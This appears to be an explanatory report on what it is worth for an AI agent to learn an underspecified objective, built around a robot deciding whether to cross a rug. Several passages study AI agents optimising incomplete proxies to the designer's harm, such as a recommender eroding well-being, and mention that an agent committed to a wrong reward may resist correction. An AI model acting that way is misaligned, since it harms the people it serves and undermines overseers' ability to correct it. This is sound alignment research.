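# The value of information for agents with underspecified objectives

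## Underspecified objectives and the value of information

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better a decision maker can expect to do if she learns some fact before she chooses. Usually the fact is about the world, such as whether there is oil under a field. But an artificial agent acts on behalf of someone else, and it may know the world well without knowing what that person wants. An agent has an underspecified objective when its instructions fit several different objectives and it treats each of them as possible. We can then ask how much it would be worth to find out which one is right.

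### Designers, agents and rewards

The usual formal setting contains a designer, an agent and an environment. The designer is the person or group whose preferences the agent should serve. The environment is whatever the agent acts on; it passes through a sequence of states, and the agent's actions influence which state comes next. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, represent the designer's preferences by a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to every state. A whole course of events then has a score, called its return, which is the sum of the rewards along the way:

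r(s₁) + γ·r(s₂) + γ²·r(s₃) + …

Here s₁, s₂, … are the successive states, and the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less.

A policy specifies what the agent does next, or the probability of each possible action, for every history of states and actions. Because most environments involve chance, one policy can lead to many courses of events. Its expected value is the average return across them, weighted by their probabilities, and the best policy for the designer is the one with the highest expected value.

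The designer's true objective is the reward function that represents what she wants, whether or not she has put it into words. Her stated objective is what she has told the agent about her true objective.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly when a reward function can represent what a designer wants. Four of their five conditions are the classical axioms of expected utility. The designer must have a judgement about every pair of prospects, though she may be indifferent, and her preferences must not run in a circle. Mixing the same third prospect into two others must not reverse her ranking of them. For any prospect that lies between a better and a worse one, some gamble on those two must be exactly as good. The fifth condition concerns time. Adding the same event to the start of two possible futures may weaken her preference between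 them, but only by a factor that depends on the event, not the futures. Some reward function and discount reproduce her preferences if and only if all five conditions hold. Bowling and colleagues prove this first for an agent with its own goals and then extend it to a designer's goals.

The four classical axioms are enough for a single choice between outcomes. Completeness, which requires a judgement about every pair of outcomes, is the hardest to justify here, because people who leave something out of an instruction have often not thought about it.

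### The robot and the rug

A designer tells a robot to cross a room quickly. The short path runs over a rug, which she hasn't mentioned. That path is worth 10 to her if she doesn't mind what happens to the rug and −10 if she does. The long path goes around the rug and is worth 6 either way. Based on what it knows about people and rugs, the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to her not minding and 0.4 to her minding. These probabilities are its prior over objectives, meaning the weights it puts on the possible true objectives before it gets more information.

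| | Rug does not matter (0.6) | Rug matters (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short path | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Long path | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The short path has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2 and the long path has an expected value of 6, so the robot takes the long path. This choice is sensible, but with probability 0.6 it wastes time, because the designer would have been happier with the short path.

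The two possible objectives treat speed the same but differ on one feature of the room. Research on robots that learn from people often defines rewards over such features. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the reward of a state is a weighted sum of its features, and the robot doesn't know the human's true weights. The human's teaching may determine some weights and leave others open, and a feature whose weight is open is underspecified. In the rug case, the instruction establishes that time matters but leaves the weight on the rug open.

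An objective can be underspecified in the same way even without instructions in words. In *If I were a well-intentioned AI... II*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) imagines an agent that has learned to run through a maze to a red door, the only red object there. It then enters a maze with a blue door and a red window. Its training fits a reward for reaching red doors, doors of any colour, or red objects of any kind. It also fits three less likely variants that reward the agent for every turn it spends next to the target, because training episodes always ended on arrival. The new maze has no red door, so the red-door candidates don't affect the agent's decision. Armstrong's agent visits both the blue door and the red window, in an order that depends on the layout and on how likely it thinks each remaining candidate is. It can try both with fairly little effort, whereas the robot cannot both drive over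 the rug and leave it alone.

An agent can average over objectives only if they are on a common scale, and expected utility theory does not supply one. Dividing both numbers in the "rug matters" column by ten gives −1 and 0.6, which leaves the preferences of a designer with that objective unchanged. She still prefers the long path. But the expected values are now 5.6 for the short path and 3.84 for the long one, so the robot drives over the rug. Armstrong therefore lists a common normalisation of the candidate reward functions among the conditions under which mixing them carries little risk of Goodhart effects, in which hard optimisation of an imperfect measure ruins what the measure stood for. The rug example makes the substantial assumption that a point is worth the same whichever objective is true, and every figure for the value of learning an objective depends on it.

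### Wrong objectives, and uncertainty about the world

A misspecified objective differs from the true one, but the agent optimises it as if it were the true one. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), also by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, the agent pursues such an objective, a proxy reward that only approximates what the designer wants. A robot that took "cross the room quickly" to be everything the designer wants would be a literal agent. It would drive straight over the rug and see no point in asking first, since it would assume it had nothing left to learn about the goal. A robot that treats its objective as underspecified could receive the same instruction and would take the designer's silence about the rug as an open question rather than as indifference.

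Uncertainty about the objective is also distinct from uncertainty about the world. The robot might not know whether the rug is slippery or whether a chair blocks the long path. A better camera would settle both questions, but it wouldn't show directly whether the designer minds about the rug. The distinction nearly disappears in the mathematics, where Marklund and colleagues place one joint probability distribution over the environment's dynamics, its starting state and the reward function. Observations of the world can also be evidence about the objective. People arrange their surroundings to suit themselves, so the state of a room carries some information about what its owner wants, a point that Marklund and colleagues credit to earlier work by Shah and colleagues. For example, a rug that has evidently been kept spotless for years is a hint that the designer cares about it. But inferring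 her preferences from the rug is different from working out whether the floor is wet.

### What it means for information to have a value

Suppose the robot can ask the designer a question before it sets off. Without an answer, it must take the path that is best on average, but an answer lets it take the path that is best given what it has heard. The value of the information is the difference between the expected values of choosing with and without the answer, which the robot calculates before it knows what the answer will be.

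Information therefore has value only through the decisions it might change. If the designer replies that the rug matters, the robot takes the long path it had already planned to take and gains nothing from the reply. All of the expected gain comes from the possibility that she replies that the rug does not matter, in which case the robot switches to the short path and is better off. The lecture notes for *ECE 307*, a University of Illinois course on engineering decisions, give the general rule that information is worth zero if it leads to the same decision in every case, that it is never worth less than zero, and that perfect information sets an upper bound on what any source can be worth. The rule applies to an idealised decision maker who gets the information free and uses it correctly.

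Statisticians and decision analysts developed the theory around 1960 to answer practical questions, such as how large a sample a firm should pay for before committing to a decision. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reissued in 2000), Raiffa and Schlaifer wanted to make utility theory and subjective probability usable for the economic analysis of sampling problems. They treated the value of information together with opportunity loss, the amount a decision maker forgoes by not choosing the best act. Ronald Howard gave the subject a more general form in a 1966 article, "Information Value Theory". The theory's core result is older. Janina Hosiasson proved in the journal *Mind* in 1931 that a decision maker should expect to choose at least as well after looking at free evidence as before, though philosophers now mostly know this result from a 1967 paper by I. J. Good.

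*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, a recent paper in decision analysis, credits Raiffa and Schlaifer with measuring information by how much it raises expected utility, and Howard with measuring it by its buying price, the most that one should pay for it. The two measures can disagree. In one of the paper's examples, two departments of a firm are equally risk-averse. The first can accept or decline a gamble that wins or loses $1,000 at even odds. The second can take a sure $1,000 or a gamble that wins $2,000 with probability 0.9 and loses $2,000 otherwise. Over a certain range of risk aversion, knowing the outcome of the first gamble in advance raises expected utility more, but knowing the outcome of the second has the higher buying price. The paper proves that the two measures always give the same ranking across different decisions only if utility is linear, which means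 that the decision maker is risk-neutral.

For an agent that maximises expected reward, the value of an answer is the expected reward it adds. If an answer raises the robot's expected reward by two points, the robot should give up at most two points to get it. Armstrong has the same trade in mind when he writes that his maze agent would give up reward to ask for clarification, and that the amount depends on the relative probabilities of the remaining candidates.

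### Why designers leave things out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that most gaps like the missing word about the rug are not careless mistakes that better instructions would fix. It compares a reward function with a contract. An ideal contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world, but economists and lawyers have known for decades that hardly anyone can write one. Even an order for a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

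Contracts are incomplete partly because people fail to think of every circumstance that could matter. Even where they could think of more, finding, evaluating and drafting terms for remote cases may cost more than the terms would save. Other matters are left out because no court could verify them, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare these to rewards that no known technique can yet implement. The first two reasons both fit the rug example. The designer may not have thought of the route, or she may have thought of it and decided that listing everything in the room was not worth her time.

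Other gaps are deliberate. The parties to a contract may leave a term open because they expect to know more later. A designer faces the same choice when she decides whether to release a system now or wait for better information about what its reward should be. This is already a question about the value of information, which she must weigh against the delay. A party may also avoid raising a contingency because doing so would reveal something the other side could use in bargaining. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that this reason applies less well to AI design, since designers do not bargain with their machines over rewards. The nearest parallel they find is a designer who deliberately hides some information from a learning algorithm so that what it learns will work better in a new setting.

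There is a further disanalogy, and it simplifies matters. A human agent has interests of her own, and much of contract theory is about paying her to set them aside. An artificial agent with an underspecified objective, as defined here, wants whatever the designer wants and lacks only the knowledge of what that is. (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield themselves use "misspecification" for incomplete and mistaken rewards alike, and they warn that an agent already committed to the wrong reward can have strategic reasons to resist correction.)

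Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use a case much like the rug to show how people manage with incomplete contracts. A robot is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward doesn't account for vases. A human worker on the same terms walks around the vase, because she reads into her contract an implied term about breakages, based on law, custom and her sense of what others would blame her for. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that artificial agents will need a similar ability to consult the norms around them.

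This is a good reason to think that an agent can often do better than guess, but some uncertainty remains. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out, the boxes might hold medical supplies that injured people need at once, in which case nobody cares about the vase, or the vase might be sacred to those same people. A rule of leaving everything undisturbed gets some of these cases wrong, and so does a rule of ignoring whatever the reward omits. In the rug example, knowledge of norms would move the robot's probability up or down from 0.6, but usually not all the way to 0 or 1. A question to the designer could remove the remaining uncertainty.

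### Whose uncertainty the prior describes

So far the 0.6 has described the robot's uncertainty. On this common reading, which Marklund and colleagues find in 2016 work by Hadfield-Menell and others, the designer knows what she wants and the prior represents the agent's uncertainty about it. Marklund and colleagues prefer to read the prior as the designer's own uncertainty before she has worked out her specification, which they call specification uncertainty. On their account, she could in principle write down her preferences in full given enough time, but before she starts she does not know what the finished version would contain.

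The expected values in the table are the same on either reading, but the effort of answering differs. If the designer already knows whether she minds about the rug, she can answer the robot's question in a few words. If she has never considered it, she must work out how much the rug means to her and how much of a hurry she is in, which is part of the effort she avoided by leaving the rug out. Marklund and colleagues assume that enough thought would always produce an answer. If it would not, the designer fails the first condition of Bowling and colleagues' theorem, and there is no true objective about the rug for the robot to learn.

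## What complete knowledge of the objective is worth

Suppose that the designer does know whether she minds about the rug, and that the robot can learn her true objective before it sets off without losing any points. With probability 0.6, it will learn that the rug does not matter and take the short path, which is then worth 10. With probability 0.4, it will learn that the rug matters and take the long path, worth 6. Its expected score before learning the objective is therefore 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4. Without the information, it always takes the long path and gets 6. Learning the objective is therefore worth 8.4 − 6 = 2.4 points.

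For the general case, write R for a possible true objective, π for a policy and V(π, R) for the expected value of that policy if R is the true objective. E[…] stands for an average over the possible objectives, weighted by the prior. The value of full information is then

E[ max over π of V(π, R) ] − max over π of E[ V(π, R) ]

The term before the minus sign, the informed value, is for an agent that chooses its policy after learning R, so it can use a different policy for each objective. The term after the minus sign, the uninformed value, is for an agent that must use the same policy whichever objective turns out to be true.

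The value of full information always equals the lowest expected regret that an uninformed agent can achieve, where regret is the best value attainable under the true objective minus the value the agent attains. If the robot takes the long path, its regret is 4 when the rug does not matter and 0 when it does, so its expected regret is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. If it takes the short path, its regret is 0 when the rug does not matter and 16 when it does, so its expected regret is 0.4 × 16 = 6.4. The lower figure, 2.4, is the same value as before. Regret here is Raiffa and Schlaifer's opportunity loss, applied to uncertainty about objectives instead of facts about the world.

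### Why the value is never negative

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis, defines this quantity as the value of reward information and proves that it is never below zero. Let R̄ be the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. The proof comes down to one equality and one inequality:

max over π of V(π, R̄) = max over π of E[ V(π, R) ] ≤ E[ max over π of V(π, R) ]

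The equality holds because a policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards of the states. The weight on a state measures how often the policy leads there, with later visits discounted. These weights depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward function. Averaging the reward functions and then evaluating the policy therefore gives the same result as evaluating the policy under each reward function and then averaging the values.

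For the inequality, take any single policy. Under each R it does at most as well as the best policy for that R, so on average it does at most as well as an agent that always has the best policy for the true R. This applies to every policy, including the best uninformed one. (A corollary in the thesis describes the best attainable value as concave in the reward function. It is in fact convex, being a maximum of linear functions, and convexity is what makes the inequality point this way.)

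*A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (Poh and Horvitz, 1996) proves the corresponding result for facts about the world. The rug table illustrates the argument. An informed agent can pick the best cell in each column, so it does at least as well as an uninformed agent, which must pick one row and take whatever it contains.

Turner's result is a special case of Good's 1967 theorem about free evidence. Good compared choosing among some acts now with running a free experiment first and choosing afterwards. Suppose the experiment has possible results e, with probabilities P(e), and let EU(a | e) be the expected utility of act a after result e. Then

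Σ P(e) · max over a of EU(a | e) ≥ max over a of Σ P(e) · EU(a | e) = max over a of EU(a)

The inequality is the same as before, but the equality on the right is new. It means that an act's expected utility today is the average of the expected utilities it might have after the experiment. This holds for an agent that will update by conditionalisation, so that its new probabilities are its old ones conditional on what it has learned. The gain is strictly positive if some possible result would make another act better than the one originally chosen. If the experiment reveals the true objective, Good's theorem becomes Turner's proposition.

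Good wanted to explain why a rational person should collect evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, recounts that both Hosiasson and Frank Ramsey anticipated his result, Ramsey in an unpublished note. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, also credits L. J. Savage's 1954 work and extends the theorem to evidence that shifts an agent's probabilities without making anything certain. That extension suits questions about preferences, since a designer may answer "probably not". Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, argues that the theorem's conclusion is false without its presuppositions.

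Poh and Horvitz also show why full information sets a ceiling. If one variable matters to the outcome only as evidence about a second, and the agent's action affects neither, then learning the first is worth at most as much as learning the second. A spotless rug is evidence about the designer's wishes, but if the state of the rug makes no other difference to her, inspecting it can't be worth more than 2.4 points to the robot. The same ceiling applies to partial or unreliable answers.

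### When the value is zero or small

Complete knowledge of the objective is worth nothing exactly when the same policy is best under every objective the agent thinks possible, even if those objectives differ greatly. Suppose the robot knows that the designer minds it driving over the rug, but not whether she assigns this a reward of −10 or −1,000. The long path is best either way, so finding out is worth nothing. Poh and Horvitz give a narrower sufficient condition, that the unknown variable doesn't affect the payoff once the agent has chosen its action. The information in the rug example is worthless even though the example doesn't meet that condition.

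The connection with regret partly answers a question Turner left open, which is when the value is small. If the agent has one policy that comes within, say, half a point of the best under every objective, full information is worth at most half a point. Information about a designer's wishes can therefore be relevant to a decision but barely improve it. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, a paper on how software should question its users, makes the same point about relevant utility information and adds that the software can safely ignore such information if the effort of obtaining it outweighs the benefit.

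The value of full information also depends on the prior. It is highest when the robot's options are closest in expected value, which need not be when the robot is most uncertain. Let p be the probability that the rug does not matter. Full information is worth 2 points at p = 0.5, where the robot is most uncertain, and peaks at 3.2 points at p = 0.8, where the short and long paths have the same expected value. Above p = 0.8, the robot would take the short path even without the information, and the value falls to zero at p = 1.

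Adding an action can raise or lower the value of full information. Suppose the robot could roll up the rug, cross, and put it back, for a payoff of 9 under either objective. The uninformed value rises to 9 and the informed value only to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6, so full information is now worth 0.6. Armstrong's maze agent has such an option, since it can visit both the blue door and the red window. Suppose instead that the robot could clean the rug as it crossed, for a payoff of 12 if the rug matters and 0 if it does not. An uninformed robot would still take the long path, because cleaning has an expected value of only 4.8. But the informed value is now 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 12 = 10.8, so full information is worth 4.8, twice as much as without the cleaning option. In general, actions that do fairly well under every objective reduce the value of information, while actions that suit one objective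 and fail under others tend to increase it.

### Longer horizons

An agent that will act for longer can use what it learns more often. If the robot faces the same choice every day and each trip over the rug does new damage, knowing the objective is worth 2.4 points per crossing. With infinitely many crossings and a discount factor of 0.9, the total value is 2.4 / (1 − 0.9) = 24 points.

A longer horizon does not always help. Suppose the first crossing ruins the rug, which subtracts 20 points if the designer minds, and later crossings do no further harm. A single crossing then gives the original table, since 10 − 20 = −10. These are the figures for several crossings without discounting:

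| Number of crossings | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed value | 8.4 | 16.8 | 25.2 | 33.6 | 42 |
| Uninformed value | 6 | 12 | 22 | 32 | 42 |
| Value of full information | 2.4 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0 |

From three crossings on, the time saved outweighs the risk to the rug, so an uninformed robot always takes the short path. By five crossings, the time saved is worth at least as much as the rug, even to a designer who cares about it. The short path is then best under both objectives, so learning which one is correct has no value.

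### Agents that expect to learn nothing

All of this assumes that the agent learns the objective before it first acts. Suppose instead that the robot never learns any more about the objective and knows that it never will. It still has its prior, but it must rank policies by E[V(π, R)], which equals V(π, R̄) by the equality in Turner's proof. So it acts exactly as if the average reward were its known objective, and an observer could not tell from its behaviour that it was uncertain. In the one-crossing case, it behaves like a robot certain that the short path is worth 2 and the long path 6. With several crossings, it behaves like a robot certain that a ruined rug subtracts 8 points, which is 0.4 × 20.

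Michael Cohen argues in a short post on the AI Alignment Forum, *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* (2023), that being uncertain about its objective is not enough to make an agent act conservatively until it knows more. However uncertain the agent is, if it does not expect any future observation to change its beliefs, it will maximise the mixture of the utility functions it considers possible. He suggests that safety proposals which appeal to uncertainty about utility should appeal instead to expected information gain, meaning how far the agent expects its beliefs about the objective to move over some period.

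If the robot with three crossings ahead will never hear from the designer, it does best to take the short path every time, for an expected 22 points. Suppose instead that she will tell it her true objective after the first crossing. If it starts with the short path, it may already have ruined the rug by then, and it still expects 22. If it starts with the long path, it gets 6 points and then expects 16.8 from making the last two crossings with full information, for a total of 22.8. The robot has the same prior in both cases, but it spares the rug on the first crossing only if it expects to learn something afterwards.

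*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), which is also a chapter of Turner's thesis, contains a general version of this result. The agent starts without knowing the true reward, and at each step the designer reveals it with fixed probability p, so the expected wait is 1/p steps. The agent's problem then reduces to a trade-off between the average reward it collects before the true reward is revealed and its expected ability to optimise the true reward afterwards. If p is high, the agent gives more weight to staying able to do well under whichever objective turns out to be true. As p approaches zero, only the average reward matters.

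Cohen's conclusion needs some qualification, because an agent that maximises the average reward may still be cautious if the average itself penalises damage heavily enough. For example, the robot with only one crossing to make takes the long path without expecting to learn anything. Expected information gain is also not quite the right substitute for uncertainty, because the prospect of learning something changes an agent's behaviour only if it could change a later decision. A robot might expect to learn exactly how much the designer minds about the rug, in the −10 or −1,000 case, and still have no reason to act differently in the meantime.

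Most replies to the post were about how much follows from it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that uncertainty about utility matters only while there is still something to learn. He said he uses the term "utility uncertainty" because it describes the change to the code, in which the programmer writes a distribution over several reward functions instead of a single reward function. Wei Dai linked to two earlier attempts to use utility uncertainty for safety and said they had not seemed very promising.

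Shah also questioned Cohen's claim that expected information gain falls to zero "pretty fast" for an agent following its own policy, because the theorem Cohen cited gives only the limit, not the rate. Cohen conceded this but said he believed the sum of the gains over all time is finite with probability one, which would make them shrink faster than 1/t. That inference needs a further assumption, such as that the gains never increase from one step to the next, because a sum can be finite even if occasional terms are large.

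The more useful exchange was about what the agent must know by the time it stops learning. Cohen thought it would need a good grasp of the true utility function by then, and that this might amount to being able to identify the optimal policy. Shah replied that this was too strong, since a household robot that never works out the ideal cleaning schedule is fine as long as it cleans fairly regularly. In this report's terms, Cohen requires the remaining value of full information to be zero, whereas Shah requires only that it be small. Shah's requirement seems more sensible, but it depends on the agent's prior being reasonable, and Shah doubted that anyone could easily construct a prior guaranteed to include the true objective. The agent calculates the value of information from its own prior, so if that prior excludes the true objective, the agent may calculate a low value even when it has much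 left to learn.

### The scale problem

All these figures depend on the common scale that the rug example assumes. Rescaling one objective changes the value of full information and can flip the robot's choice, even though nobody's preferences have changed. According to a lemma in Turner's thesis, multiplying a reward function by a positive constant multiplies its best attainable value by that constant. Suppose we multiply the "rug does not matter" column by ten.

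| | Rug does not matter (0.6) | Rug matters (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short path | 100 | −10 | 56 |
| Long path | 60 | 6 | 38.4 |

The uninformed robot now drives over the rug. With full information, its expected score would be 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 6 = 62.4, so knowing the objective is worth 62.4 − 56 = 6.4 points instead of 2.4.

Only multiplication causes this trouble. Adding 50 to both payoffs in one column raises the informed and uninformed values by the same amount, so the value of full information doesn't change. If we multiply the "rug does not matter" column in this example by a factor k, the value of full information is 2.4k until k reaches about 2.67, where the two paths tie, and then stays at 6.4 however large k becomes. Above that point, the robot already takes the path that is best if the rug does not matter, so the information helps only if the rug turns out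 to matter.

In *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, Boutilier (2003) examined software that makes decisions for a user whose utility function it doesn't know for certain. Given a distribution over the user's possible utility functions, the system maximises what he calls "expected expected utility", which averages over outcomes and then over utility functions. He points out that the resulting decisions are sensitive to how each utility function is represented, and he uses the axioms of decision theory to ask when such decisions are sensible. The question also matters for games with incomplete information, which rest on distributions over utility functions too.

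A common convention is to give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) uses this convention to assign utilities to all other outcomes. An outcome has utility q if the user is indifferent between it and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability q and the worst otherwise. This is harmless for one person with one utility function, since the scale is arbitrary. But applying the convention separately to several candidate objectives fixes how much weight each one gets relative to the others.

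The rug example shows how this normalisation can go wrong. If the outcomes of the two paths are the only ones on the list, each column becomes a 1 and a 0. The short path then has an expected value of 0.6 and the long path 0.4, so the robot drives over the rug. On the original scale, choosing the wrong path lost 16 points when the rug mattered and only 4 when it didn't, but the normalisation removes that difference. Dividing each column by the standard deviation of its payoffs leads to the same choice.

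A longer list of outcomes can fix this problem. Suppose it includes a house fire, worth −90 under both objectives, and a quick crossing with the rug safely rolled up, worth 10 under both. If these are set to 0 and 1, the short path is worth 1 or 0.8, depending on the objective, and the long path is worth 0.96 under both. The robot goes around the rug again, and full information is worth 0.024, which is the original 2.4 on a scale a hundred times smaller. This works only because the fire is equally bad under both objectives and the ideal crossing is equally good. The convention still depends on an assumption about scale, but the assumption is now about the two outcomes at the ends, where it may be easier to defend.

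In the rug case, a more natural solution is to use time as the common unit, because the designer asked for a quick crossing and both candidate objectives include a preference for speed. This assumes that her time is worth the same to her whether or not she minds about the rug. The short path saves 4 points' worth of time, so a value of 2.4 means that the robot should spend at most 60 per cent of the time saved on finding out what she wants. Multiplying one column by ten would mean that she was in ten times as much of a hurry if she did not mind about the rug, and nothing in her instruction suggests that. Where the candidate objectives share no such feature, the choice of scale is harder to justify, and so is any single figure for the value of information.

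### How hard the value is to compute

Another way to handle uncertain payoffs is to ask for the most that information could be worth under any payoffs. Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *What You Earn from What You Learn*, do this for extensive-form decision problems, which represent a decision as a tree. At some points in the tree chance determines what happens next, and at others the decision maker chooses. An information set groups the points she can't tell apart, so she has to choose the same action at all of them. Berker and colleagues divide the best expected payoff with the extra information by the best expected payoff without it, and define the value of information as the largest such ratio over all non-negative payoffs.

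To fit the rug into this framework, we let chance pick the true objective at the start, which puts the robot at one of two points that it can't distinguish. The value of perfect information in this tree is 2, the same as in Berker and colleagues' example of a used-car buyer who can't tell good cars from lemons. This means that knowing the objective can at most double the robot's expected payoff, whatever non-negative payoffs we attach to the two paths. Because the value is a maximum over all such payoffs, multiplying one column by a constant doesn't change it, but it also no longer describes this particular designer. And because it is a ratio, it depends on where we put the zero, unlike the difference used above.

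For a single choice with n possible objectives and m actions, the largest ratio of informed to uninformed value is the smaller of n and m. If the objectives are grouped by which action is best under each, the number of groups is at most the smaller of n and m. An uninformed agent can always choose the action that suits the group contributing most to the informed value, so it secures at least that group's share.

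The problem becomes hard when the decision maker makes several choices in sequence. Berker and colleagues start from an informed strategy and list the outcomes it can lead to. They join two outcomes with a line whenever no single uninformed strategy could lead to both. They then count how many uninformed strategies it takes to cover all the outcomes, allowing fractions of a strategy. The value of information is roughly the largest such count for any informed strategy. The value of perfect information is always a whole number for a decision maker who never forgets what she has seen and done.

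Deciding whether that number reaches a given threshold is NP-complete, meaning that one can check a proposed solution quickly but nobody knows an efficient way to find one in every case. Berker and colleagues prove this by translating the maximum coverage problem, which is to choose k sets that together contain as many elements as possible, into a decision tree whose value of perfect information is exactly the number of elements covered. Known results about maximum coverage then imply that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer better than about 63 per cent of the true value. The calculation stays feasible when every information set is small. In trees like the robot's, where only the objective is hidden, this means having few candidate objectives.

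These results concern the search for the worst case over all payoffs. If the payoffs are known and the whole tree is written out, a decision maker with perfect recall can solve it with and without the information and compare the results. The practical difficulty is then the size of the tree, which can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

Forgetting makes the worst-case problem even harder. A designer might tell an agent the true objective early on, but the agent might forget it before choosing. Berker and colleagues call the gain from restoring such memories the value of recall. It can be a fraction, such as 5/2 in one of their examples. Computing it is complete for a class one level above NP, so the solvers that often handle NP-complete problems well in practice do not apply.

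## How an incomplete objective differs from a wrong one

So far, the robot has known that its instruction is incomplete. A literal robot assumes the same instruction is complete, so it drives straight over the rug.

### Splitting the loss

The literal robot's short path has an expected score of 2. With full information it could expect 8.4, so it falls short by 6.4 points. A robot that treats the objective as underspecified, but learns nothing more about it, takes the long path and scores 6. We can use that middle figure to split the shortfall:

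8.4 − 2 = (6 − 2) + (8.4 − 6) = 4.0 + 2.4

The 4.0 points are the loss from treating the objective as complete. The robot could avoid this loss without more information from the designer, by allowing for the possibility that she cares about the rug. The 2.4 points are the value of the information she left out. Better planning cannot recover them, because the robot needs to find out which objective is true.

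The same split works in general. If π_L is the literal agent's policy, then

expected shortfall = ( max over π of E[ V(π, R) ] − E[ V(π_L, R) ] ) + value of full information

Neither part can be negative, but either can be zero. Suppose the designer had told the robot to protect the rug no matter what, and the probability that she actually cares about it was still 0.4. A literal robot would take the long path and score 6, the same as the uncertain robot, so it would lose nothing by taking its objective literally, even though that objective might well be wrong.

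The 4.0 is also an average over two cases. The literal robot beats the uncertain one by 4 points when the rug doesn't matter and does worse by 16 when it does, so its average loss is 0.4 × 16 − 0.6 × 4 = 4.0. A designer who compared the two robots only in rooms where the rug doesn't matter would prefer the literal one.

### How much a mistaken agent thinks a question is worth

The literal robot gives probability 1 to the rug not mattering. It therefore calculates that asking a question is worth nothing, because it is certain of the reply and would take the short path anyway. Under the original probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a truthful reply that the robot acted on would raise its expected score by 6.4, from 2 to 8.4.

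An agent that is almost certain can make nearly the same mistake. Suppose the robot wrongly gives the harmless case a probability of 0.95. It then expects 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−10) = 9 from the short path, and 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 6 = 9.8 if it asks first. It therefore values the question at 0.8 points, when it is actually worth 6.4. If asking took up one point's worth of time, the robot would not ask, and would forgo an expected net gain of 5.4.

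The table shows the same calculation for several priors. The last column uses the original probabilities throughout.

| Robot's probability that the rug does not matter | Path if it doesn't ask | Value it puts on asking | Actual expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Long | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.7 | Long | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.85 | Short | 2.4 | 6.4 |
| 0.95 | Short | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| 1 | Short | 0 | 6.4 |

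A slightly wrong prior does little harm as long as the robot still takes the long path. At 0.7, the robot slightly overestimates the value of asking a question. The error becomes serious above 0.8, where the robot switches to the short path. As its confidence rises further, its estimate of the question's value falls, while the actual gain from asking stays at 6.4. At 0.85, its estimate is 2.4, which happens to match a well-informed robot's estimate even though it is based on a wrong prior.

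The literal robot in the bottom row gains the 6.4 points only if the designer can replace its objective outright. An agent that updates by conditionalisation can't learn something to which it gave probability zero, so if she told the robot that she minds about the rug, it would have to treat her reply as a mistake or as noise. The robot at 0.95 can take her answer into account.

### When an omission costs more and more

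Ignoring the rug can lose at most 16 points. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when an omission can make the designer's loss arbitrarily large. In their model, a state of the world consists of L attributes, and the designer wants more of each. Her stated objective, the proxy, rewards only J of them, where J is smaller than L. A resource constraint limits how much of everything the world can contain, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. The agent keeps changing the world until its proxy score approaches the highest attainable value.

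One example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they reward the system only for the first two because these are easier to measure. The designers' true utility rises at first, then levels off and falls as the system diverts resources from diversity and well-being. The same happens when the proxy contains any other pair of these attributes.

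Their main theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for every proxy that omits an attribute to eventually drive true utility down to any given level, however low, or below it, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states worth at least u to the designer is compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, this means that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable.

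The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among the feasible states worth at least u. From there, the agent can still lower an omitted attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one. The new state has a higher proxy score than any feasible state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u. An agent that pushes its proxy score towards the maximum therefore ends up in states worth less than u, whichever optimisation method it uses. Conversely, if the set of feasible states worth at least u is not compact for some u, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a proxy that an agent can maximise while true utility keeps returning to at least u.

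### Which assumptions matter

A two-attribute example helps show what the theorem depends on. Let x be a household robot's speed and y the condition of the house, both measured from a reference level of zero. The designer's utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), so each attribute matters more to her the lower it gets. The resource constraint is x + y ≤ 0. Her best outcome is x = y = 0, where her utility is −2. Suppose the robot starts with x = −2 and y = 2, and she rewards it for speed alone.

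| Speed x | Condition of the house y | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | −7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | −2 | −7.5 |
| 4 | −4 | −54.6 |

Utility first rises and then falls without limit. Each of the following changes would prevent this.

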